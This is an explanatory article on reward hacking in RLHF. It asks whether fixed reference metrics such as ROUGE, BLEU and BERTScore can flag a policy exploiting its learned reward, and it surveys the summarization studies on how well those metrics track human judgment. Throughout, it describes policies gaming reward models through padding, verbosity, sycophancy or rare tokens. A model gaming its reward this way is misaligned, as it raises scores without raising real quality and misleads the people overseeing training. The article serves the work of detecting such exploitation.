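# Can fixed reference metrics catch a policy that is exploiting its learned reward?

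## Learned rewards, reference metrics and the question between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when a good output is easy to recognize but hard to specify, as with summaries or chat. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which output in a pair people will choose. The language model then learns to write text that the reward model scores highly. This score is the *learned reward*. The language model in training is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt.

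A learned reward is a prediction, so it has errors. Long training tends to push the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and then the reward keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. The reward curve looks the same whether or not the outputs are improving, so a second measurement is needed to tell the difference.

*Reference metrics*, one candidate for catching this exploitation, are much older than RLHF. Researchers in translation and summarization have long used them to score a system's output by its resemblance to stored *reference texts*, usually ones that people wrote. The best known are ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. If the learned reward rises during training while ROUGE falls, the policy may be exploiting its reward, but the same pattern also appears in policies that really did improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and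 colleagues, 2020) describes trained summarizers whose work people preferred even to the reference summaries, although they scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models they started from. The open question is what a falling reference metric is evidence of, and how strong that evidence is.

### How a policy learns from comparisons

The raw material is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every output has a hidden score and that only the difference between two scores affects which one a rater picks:

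$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of one means the rater picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of two means 88%. The reward model that produces $r_\theta$ is typically itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss small on average over the comparisons:

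$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen output two points below.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change this loss, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. The loss also covers only outputs that appear in the comparisons, so the score for any other kind of text is an extrapolation.

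In the next stage the policy $\pi$ writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

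The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL distance* (strictly it isn't a distance, since swapping the two models changes its value). The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. An output that the policy has made a hundred times as likely as it was under the starting model needs an extra $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$ in reward to offset the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one narrow kind of output and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it, according to Lambert, and researchers watch the KL distance during training partly because a very large value can indicate an ordinary bug.

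Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Preference optimization* is the general name for training on comparisons by any of these methods. Errors remain a problem with all of them. Lambert counts DPO and its relatives among the methods prone to over-optimization, and a policy trained with an AI judge also inherits the judge's biases.

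### Exploitation, drift and improvement

Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of an output, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the learned reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. On their account, high reward goes with real quality early in training, because the policy still writes the sort of text that the raters compared. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward text that the comparisons barely covered, where superficial traits dominate the score. Verbosity and an authoritative tone are typical examples, since both often accompanied the preferred answer in the training data. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens which score well because of an accident of reward-model training.

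*Exploitation* means raising the learned reward through its errors, so that true quality falls or fails to rise with it. It is also called reward hacking, reward gaming and, in one common usage, over-optimization. *Drift* is any change, good or bad, in the policy's outputs from those of the starting model, and the KL distance measures its size. Real improvement also requires drift.

Turning exploitation into a formal definition is harder than it looks. Suppose someone trains a policy on the true reward multiplied by minus one. True quality collapses, but calling this "hacking" seems wrong, because the signal was never a sensible stand-in for quality. Or suppose the outputs end up mediocre. How bad do they have to be? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, answer both questions by reference to the starting policy. Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the average of a reward $r$ over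 the outputs of $\pi$, and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviation of $r$ over the outputs of $\pi_0$. For a language model, their first condition is that the two rewards correlate on what the starting policy writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde r(x,y) - J(\pi_0,\tilde r)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}\cdot\frac{r^*(x,y) - J(\pi_0,r^*)}{\sigma_{r^*}}\right] = \rho > 0$$

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy that someone optimized for $\tilde r$ ends up with lower true reward than the policy it started from:

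$$J(\pi, r^*) < J(\pi_0, r^*)$$

One of their examples comes from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate a flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, given how people normally drive. But a policy optimized for average speed parks its cars across the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast and leaves other drivers stuck on the ramps. Average speed did correlate with short commutes, but only for the behavior on which the designer had implicitly checked it.

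Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that ties the danger to the amount of drift:

$$\frac{J(\pi,r^*)-J(\pi_0,r^*)}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde r)-J(\pi_0,\tilde r)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of drift, which grows much faster than the KL distance when the policy favors outputs that the starting model almost never produced. The bound guarantees real improvement as long as the gain in learned reward, measured in standard deviations, exceeds a penalty for drift. With a gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee holds up to a $\chi^2$ of about 1.3 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 5.3 if it is 0.9. Beyond that point true quality may still be rising, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

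In their language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger, more robust one stood in for true quality. Optimizing the proxy with no penalty lowered the median "true" reward from 16.37 to 9.16, whereas optimizing with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The larger model was still an imperfect measure of quality, and they did not train a policy on it because they had found that enough optimization pressure would lead a policy to hack it too.

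Their threshold is demanding for monitoring. A policy that improves and then loses half of its gain still beats its starting model, so their definition doesn't count this as a failure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking more loosely, as high proxy reward without satisfying the true objective, and lists length bias and sycophancy among its forms. The looser definition fits the decision a developer actually faces, which is when to stop training. However, anyone who uses it to report that quality "fell" needs to say whether the comparison is with the starting model or an earlier checkpoint.

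The starting policy usually comes from supervised training on human-written examples. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, began from a model trained to predict the same kind of Reddit summaries that serve as references for computing ROUGE. Such a model already favors wording like that of the references. Preference optimization then shifts probability toward other wordings, whether the new outputs are better, worse or merely different, so a drop in overlap is roughly what one should expect from drift alone.

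### The formulas, and one sentence worked through

ROUGE counts *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. With $c_{\text{ref}}(g)$ and $c_{\text{out}}(g)$ for the number of times n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference and in the output,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_{\text{out}}(g),\, c_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_{\text{ref}}(g)}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\text{out},\text{ref})}{\text{number of words in ref}}$$

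ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. These are *recall* scores $R$, the share of the reference that the output recovers. Dividing by the output's count instead gives *precision* $P$. Many researchers report $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ and also call it ROUGE.

In an invented example, the reference is "The storm closed the coast road on Monday" and the output is "The storm closed the road." The reference has eight words, and all five words of the output occur in it, so ROUGE-1 recall is 5/8 = 0.625, precision is 5/5 = 1, and $F_1$ is 0.77. Three of the reference's seven pairs of adjacent words occur in the output, so ROUGE-2 recall is 3/7 = 0.43.

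Suppose the output above came from the starting model, and that the source article also gave the day on which the road reopens. Here are four outputs that further training might produce in its place:

| Output | Change in quality | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm closed the road. | (starting point) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| A storm has shut the road. | none, only reworded | 0.38 | 0.43 |
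| The coast road, shut by a storm on Monday, reopens on Friday. | better | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The storm closed the road, and it is vital that everyone stays safe. | worse, padded | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| The storm closed the coast road on Tuesday. | worse, false | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The harmless rewording, the improvement and the padding all lower the $F_1$ score, while the false sentence raises it. Only the harmless rewording lowers recall. This constructed example can't show how often these things happen, but it shows that drift, improvement and exploitation can each lower the same score, and that whether padding lowers ROUGE-1 can depend on whether the score is $F_1$ or recall.

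BLEU, a metric from machine translation, works from precision. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, write it as

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell_{\text{out}} > \ell_{\text{ref}}\\ e^{\,1-\ell_{\text{ref}}/\ell_{\text{out}}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference (again with capped counts), the weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each, and $\ell$ is length in words. Precision alone would favor very short outputs, which contain little that could fail to match, and the brevity penalty BP is there to offset this. For the starting output above, the four precisions are 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and their geometric mean is 0.71. With five words against eight the brevity penalty is $e^{-0.6} = 0.55$, so BLEU comes to 0.39. With several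 references for one prompt, an n-gram counts as matched up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them, which leaves more room for legitimate variation.

Counting exact words penalizes paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars," for which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars." Their alternative uses the language model BERT to turn every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on its context, and then matches each token with its most similar counterpart in the other text. For reference vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and output vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$, all of length one,

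$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_j u_i^\top v_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i u_i^\top v_j, \qquad F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{BERT}}\,R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}}+R_{\text{BERT}}}$$

BERTScore should give more credit for "shut" in place of "closed." It is less clear that it would do so for "reopens on Friday," which has no counterpart in the reference under any measure of similarity. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a small drop can be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues propose rescaling them to $(F_{\text{BERT}}-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. This spreads the scores out without changing their ranking.

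### What an alarm can mean

Developers might still use such a metric as a monitor, partly because it is fast and inexpensive. Chang and colleagues report that scoring outputs with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and human ratings are slower and more expensive than either. Once the references exist, a developer can score every checkpoint.

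The better argument for a reference metric is that its formula and references stay fixed throughout training, so scores taken months apart are comparable. That isn't true of a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's newest outputs. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. The policy also isn't rewarded for matching the references, so training puts no direct pressure on it to find the metric's weaknesses. But this independence is easy to lose. Chang and colleagues use BLEU as the training reward, and in such a run BLEU is no longer an outside check. Picking checkpoints or settings by their ROUGE score also makes ROUGE less independent, though to a lesser degree.

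A metric that isn't used in training can also still share the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates long outputs and the monitor is ROUGE recall, which extra words can raise but never lower, both scores may rise while the summaries get worse.

Whether a given signal was right depends on what people think of the outputs. For a stretch of training over which the learned reward rises, there are four possibilities:

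| | Human judgment rises | Human judgment falls or stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference metric falls** | False alarm | Correct alarm |
| **Reference metric does not fall** | Correct silence | Miss |

If the learned reward rose for each of the invented sentences, then $F_1$ gives a false alarm for the useful sentence about the reopening, gives a correct alarm for the padded one, and misses the one with the wrong day. A *divergence* is a rising reward together with a reference metric that falls or stays flat. The flat case is the weaker form, because the metric hasn't got worse. The table does not count a flat metric as an alarm. A developer who does will catch more exploitation but also stop more healthy runs.

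Human judgment is itself a noisy proxy for true quality. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers who compared the same pairs of summaries agreed only about 73% of the time. Raters may also favor the same traits that the reward model scores highly, since it was trained on judgments like theirs.

How informative an alarm is depends on how often the metric falls when a policy is exploiting its reward and how often it falls when a policy is improving. Suppose that exploitation and improvement are equally likely beforehand, and that the metric falls in 80% of exploiting runs and 60% of improving ones. An alarm then raises the probability of exploitation from 50% to 57%, which hardly justifies stopping a run. If the metric fell in only 10% of improving runs, the same alarm would raise the probability to 89%.

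## How well reference metrics track human judgment of summaries

The closest large body of evidence on how often a reference metric falls in exploiting runs, and how often in improving ones, comes from research on summarization. Researchers collect summaries from many systems, ask people to rate them, and check whether a metric ranks the systems in the same order as the ratings do. Most of this work uses news articles. In the standard dataset, CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM), the reference summary is the set of bullet-point highlights that ran beside each article. In XSum, which comes from BBC news, it is the bold text at the top of the page.

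These studies mostly compare finished systems from different research groups, whereas a monitor compares checkpoints of a single policy. Some of the more encouraging correlations probably don't hold when comparing checkpoints.

### System-level and summary-level correlation

Suppose $J$ systems each summarize the same $n$ articles. Write $m_{ij}$ for the metric's score of system $j$'s summary of article $i$, $h_{ij}$ for the human rating of that summary, and $K$ for any correlation coefficient. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, distinguish two quantities:

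$$K_{\text{sys}} = K\left(\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_{i1},\dots,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_{iJ}\right],\ \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{i1},\dots,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{iJ}\right]\right)$$

$$K_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i K\big([m_{i1},\dots,m_{iJ}],\ [h_{i1},\dots,h_{iJ}]\big)$$

System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all articles and then compares the averages. Summary-level correlation compares the summaries of one article at a time and then averages the results. The two can differ completely, as in this invented case with three systems and two articles:

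| System | Article 1: metric / human | Article 2: metric / human | Average: metric / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 2 | 34 / 2 | 22 / 2 |
| B | 30 / 3 | 32 / 3 | 31 / 3 |
| C | 50 / 4 | 30 / 4 | 40 / 4 |

Many of the studies use Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. The metric and the raters agree on the order of every pair when scores are averaged across articles, so the system-level $\tau$ is 1. They also agree on every pair for article 1 ($\tau$ = 1), but they disagree on every pair for article 2 ($\tau$ = −1). The summary-level $\tau$ is the mean of these two values, which is 0.

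A metric can also rank summaries of the same article well but rank systems poorly. Among systems that copy sentences from the article, Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore, which compares embeddings as BERTScore does, had a summary-level correlation of 0.74 with human judgment but a system-level correlation of only 0.05. This could happen if different systems did best on different articles. The metric could then identify the better summary of each article, but the systems' averages would be so close that their order was mostly noise.

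A developer who plots the average ROUGE score of every checkpoint is relying on system-level correlation. Summary-level correlation matters more for finding the particular outputs that exploit the reward. System-level correlations are often higher because averaging over thousands of prompts reduces random error. Averaging does not correct an error that goes in the same direction on every output, such as a penalty for wording that differs from the references.

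Without ties, a metric with correlation $\tau$ to human judgment orders a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs correctly, so a $\tau$ of 0.4 means 70% of pairs. If the same figure held for pairs of checkpoints, and the metric were as likely to miss a decline as an improvement, a fall in the metric would raise a 50% chance of decline to 70%. The assumption of equal errors is the doubtful one, because drift alone tends to lower overlap with the references.

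### Three sets of human ratings

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, gathered the outputs of 16 neural summarizers on 100 CNN/DM articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether it selects the important content). The metrics had 11 references per article to work with, the original and ten more, which is a generous setting. These are some of the system-level values of $\tau$ against the expert ratings:

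| Metric | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore ($F$) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Length of the summary | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

ROUGE-1 orders about 71% of pairs correctly for relevance and 63% for coherence. ROUGE-L orders 54% correctly for coherence, which is close to chance. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the higher figures for consistency reflect how little the systems of that period paraphrased. A system that copies long passages from the article rarely gets facts wrong and tends to share word sequences with the references. The average length of the copied passages, a measure that doesn't use the references, reached 0.65 on consistency. So a policy that learns to paraphrase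 accurately could score lower on ROUGE without making more factual errors.

The human ratings have problems too. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the crowd workers' average scores and the experts' scores. The experts also agreed poorly with one another until a second round, in which they revisited their larger disagreements and could see each other's scores. A developer who checks a metric's warning with crowd ratings may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who hires experts.

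The correlations on the same data are lower at the level of single summaries. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.33 between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of relevance, and 0.17 for coherence.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested whether metrics can pick out good summaries. They used existing crowd ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, of five summaries for each of 500 CNN/DM articles. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article. They tried twelve metrics, including versions of ROUGE and BLEU and the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings. Depending on the metric, only 39% to 44% of the summaries classified as good met this standard, and the metrics missed more than half of the good ones.

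Even those figures may overstate how well the metrics perform. Ignoring ties, at most two summaries in five can count as good under the definition, so picking at random would succeed up to 40% of the time. The metrics' margin over chance depends on how many summaries fell below the 0.5 mark.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, five people rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3. One system, which its developers had trained with ROUGE as the reward, averaged 1.66, and another, Refresh, averaged 2.27. But Refresh had the lower ROUGE-L score, 36.6 against 37.8. Böhm and colleagues attribute this to the first system's longer summaries (94.5 tokens on average against 83.4) and cite evidence that ROUGE $F_1$ rises with length between roughly 50 and 110 tokens. This complicates the idea that padding lowers $F_1$. If a reward model overrates long summaries, a policy could exploit that and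 gain ROUGE as well, so the metric would miss the exploitation, at least until the summaries became much longer than the references.

The study by Bhandari and colleagues was larger, with 25 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles, and more favorable to ROUGE. They split each reference into short facts, 10.5 on average, and four crowd workers marked which of these they could infer from each system's summary. For systems that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2 correlated best with the resulting scores. On a dataset from 2008, MoverScore and a metric based on word-pair distributions had correlated best, so a published correlation depends on the dataset and the systems as well as the metric.

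The human scores in the study by Bhandari and colleagues are careful counts of how much of the reference each summary contains. For example, they divided a reference about Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto into 13 facts, and a summary from a system called BART covered seven of them. The summary also named the stadium and explained that the scoring record dated from 1992, but neither detail counted because neither was in the reference. Wang, Liang and colleagues observe that simple similarity metrics do very well on datasets like this, where the human scores themselves depend on the references. The results are therefore good evidence that ROUGE can detect missing reference content, but much weaker evidence about whether readers would prefer a summary that scores well.

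### Systems of similar quality

Metrics can easily rank a strong system above a very weak one, and a few such pairs can considerably raise a metric's correlation with human judgment. Successive checkpoints of one policy are usually much closer in quality.

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) tested metrics indirectly, by comparing them with each other, because human ratings of high-scoring summaries did not exist. Peyrard used a genetic algorithm to produce about 160,000 summaries, optimizing for one metric at a time, and kept only those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. On older summaries that did have human ratings, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L agreed fairly well, with a $\tau$ of 0.53. On the high-scoring summaries, $\tau$ fell to −0.19. At least one of the two metrics must be a poor guide to quality in that range, though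 these data aren't enough to tell which.

Several members of the team behind the 25-system study replied in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). They divided each article's summaries into thirds by average score and computed the agreement between metrics within each third. On Peyrard's data, $\tau$ between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.69 over the full range, but 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.32 in the middle and 0.49 at the top. This suggests that the metrics disagree because the range is narrow, and that high quality itself has little to do with it. Peyrard's selection rule probably also contributed to his negative correlations. He kept every summary that did well on *at least one* metric, which brought in many that did well on exactly one and so lowered the correlations.

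The effect of a narrow range follows from simple statistics. Suppose human ratings rise linearly with the metric, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and the correlation over a diverse set of systems is $\rho$. In a subset where the metric's standard deviation is only a fraction $u$ of its value in the full set, the correlation becomes

$$\rho_u = \frac{u\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

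With $\rho = 0.8$ and $u = 1/4$, this is 0.32. The metric is the same, but the scatter is now large relative to the differences the metric has to detect.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent summarization papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DM was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). They then recomputed ROUGE's $\tau$ with human ratings using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by at most 0.5 points. It fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on the SummEval ratings and from 0.73 to 0 on the ratings from the 25-system study. BERTScore's $\tau$ on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

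A $\tau$ of 0.08 means the metric orders 54% of pairs correctly. If checkpoints behave like these systems, a fall of half a ROUGE point between checkpoints is almost no evidence that the summaries got worse. Deutsch and colleagues warn that the estimates for close pairs are rough. The closest fifth is only 24 of the 120 pairs that sixteen systems make, and there may be too few human ratings to tell which system in such a pair is better.

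Raters judged summaries of only 100 articles in the CNN/DM test set, but a metric can score summaries of all 11,490. Using the whole set cut the variance of the systems' metric scores by about 99%, though the variance in the human ratings remains. With only the 100 rated articles, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be nearly useless or very good. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) counts this uncertainty among the main weaknesses of the existing benchmarks.

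Deutsch and colleagues note that ROUGE usually ranks two systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points. They also expect steady gains in a metric over several years to reflect real gains in quality, even if many of the individual steps are noise. By analogy, a long decline of several points during training should be stronger evidence of worsening summaries than one small drop. But most of the systems in these datasets had been trained on CNN/DM references to produce similar summaries, whereas a policy under preference optimization moves further from its references throughout training, so a long decline could also reflect that drift.

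When Bhandari and colleagues kept only the top few of their 25 systems, ROUGE-2 still tracked the human scores among systems that write their own sentences, and ROUGE did better than before among systems that copy. When they pooled both kinds, every metric lost its correlation with the human scores as the group of top systems shrank, and some correlations turned negative. They did not test significance because there were too few systems. These results suggest that a metric may be reasonably good at comparing systems that work in the same way and still fail on a mixed group.

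### When the references are worse than the outputs

Using a reference metric means assuming that a summary is good if it resembles the references. This assumption is doubtful for the standard news datasets. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers rated the first three sentences of CNN/DM articles higher on average than the reference summaries (6.23 versus 5.54 out of 7).

The SummEval experts also rated the references below the first three sentences of the article, at 3.26 against 4.16 for coherence and 3.77 against 4.14 for relevance. Looking into why, Fabbri and colleagues found that many references contained links and teasers for other articles, which raters treated as invented content. One reference about a football transfer, for example, ends with a prompt to click for the latest Manchester United news. Other references were bullet points joined into a paragraph with nothing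 to connect them.

XSum has a different defect, which is that its references often contain facts the input text doesn't support. This happens because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference and removes it from the text to be summarized. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked 100 XSum articles and gave the references a faithfulness score of 0.37, where 1 means they found every summary faithful. If a policy starts out imitating such references and then learns to stop inventing details, its summaries improve, but its ROUGE score may well fall.

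The same work links the quality of metrics to the quality of references. For 18 model settings, it reports how well system-level scores matched human ratings on each dataset. On CNN/DM, ROUGE-L had a $\tau$ of 0.72 with relevance. On XSum, its $\tau$ was 0.71 with coherence, where the references are decent, and −0.27 with faithfulness, where they are very poor. The negative value means that systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. BERTScore had a similar $\tau$ with faithfulness, −0.23.

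When the references are weak in some respect, a policy that improves in that respect has to move away from them, so false alarms become likely. A reference metric can be useful for relevance and misleading for faithfulness on the same outputs, so a developer needs to know how reliable it is for each quality, which a single overall figure doesn't show.

### Prompted models and the limits of large gaps

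The arrival of instruction-following models in 2022 tested whether large gaps in ROUGE can be trusted. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO, a leading summarizer at the time, was trained on each dataset's reference summaries. T0 was trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets. Text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was prompted only to summarize the article in a given number of sentences.

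Crowd workers read summaries of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles and chose the best and worst. By majority vote, GPT-3's was the best, or tied for best, on 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. On the BBC articles the figures were 57%, 20% and 30%. Then Goyal and colleagues ran the metrics on 500 articles from each standard test set:

| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum | BERTScore, CNN | BERTScore, XSum |
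|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 41.0 | 0.864 | 0.901 |
| T0 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 0.859 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 0.858 | 0.869 |

GPT-3, the system people liked best, scored lowest in every column. On XSum it trailed BRIO by more than 20 ROUGE-L points, far more than the 5 to 10 points that had seemed safe. The human ratings and metric scores came from different articles, because Goyal and colleagues wanted people to rate summaries of recent news that GPT-3 couldn't have seen in training, but the choice of articles is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Annotators' preferences did vary, and all three chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles.

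T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE for every dataset except Newsroom, the only one of the four that T0 had not been trained on. This suggests that much of what ROUGE rewarded was familiarity with the style of a dataset's references.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found the same split with ten language models and two specialized summarizers. ROUGE-L tended to favor the specialized summarizers over the language models, contrary to the human ratings. Among the language models alone, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points usually corresponded to better human ratings, but a lead that large was not a reliable guide when comparing the two types of system.

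Preference optimization often moves a policy from one group to the other. The policy may start as a model trained on the references, like BRIO, and end closer in style to text-davinci-002. A fall in ROUGE between those two points resembles the comparison where the metrics ranked the systems opposite to human judgment. (Stiennon and colleagues also found that ROUGE agreed less with their labelers after preference training.) A fall between two later checkpoints that share a style resembles the comparisons within a group, and deserves more attention. This is an inference from separate systems, because none of these studies followed a single policy through training.

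All of these models are several generations old. The mechanism should, if anything, be stronger for current models, whose summaries are better than text-davinci-002's and less likely to resemble the highlights on a 2015 news page.

### Whether better references restore the correlation

These results could be largely due to bad references rather than flaws in the metrics. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues tested this by hiring six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each. A sample of the new references scored 0.93 for faithfulness, against 0.64 for the originals. Replacing the XSum references with the new ones changed ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness from negative to clearly positive.

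Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, got a similar result much more cheaply by having large language models write the references. They recomputed system-level $\tau$ on three existing sets of human ratings (SummEval and the two from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues), using references from Qwen1.5-72B and from Llama 2 70B. With Qwen's references, the average correlation with relevance across the three sets rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for ROUGE-L and from 0.43 to 0.73 for BERTScore. The largest gains were on XSum, where ROUGE-L rose from 0.26 to 0.71.

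Results for coherence were mixed. BERTScore's average correlation with coherence rose only from 0.53 to 0.59, and ROUGE-L's correlation on XSum fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The drop fits the earlier pattern, since the original XSum references were already coherent. It also makes sense that matching words or tokens is a poor measure of how well one sentence follows from another, whatever the source of the reference.

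Xu and colleagues then scored 19 small models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 news articles. Measured against references from the two large models, the specialized summarizer Pegasus averaged a BERTScore of 62.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), below several small general-purpose models such as TinyLlama at 67.6. Goyal and colleagues had used the original references and found that Pegasus scored at least as high as GPT-3 on every dataset. The two studies used different models and versions of BERTScore, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the choice of references largely determines which family of systems scores higher.

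Chang and colleagues also found BLEU more useful with references from strong models. Such references help a monitor only if they reflect quality and not just the house style of large language models. Xu and colleagues averaged over references from two different models because a system might score higher simply for belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the references. They collected no new human ratings for the small models, so the ranking has not been checked against human judgment. Preference optimization adds another risk. If a developer takes the references from the same model that serves as the AI judge, the reference metric and the learned reward may both favor the same superficial traits.

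Even with good references, a metric can penalize a summary for a legitimate difference in style. The freelance writers and text-davinci-002 had very different styles. The passages the model copied from the article averaged about 12 words, while the writers' averaged about two. Annotators who compared the two kinds of summary liked them equally often overall, but barely agreed with each other about which was better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some preferred the writers' summaries and others the model's, and one annotator who wrote in the freelancers' style preferred the model's 57% of the time. A policy could drift from one of these styles to the other and lose a lot of ROUGE against the writers' references without its summaries getting better or worse. Having several references per article in different styles would reduce this problem, but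 each summary takes a writer 12 to 15 minutes.

### What embedding similarity adds and what it overlooks

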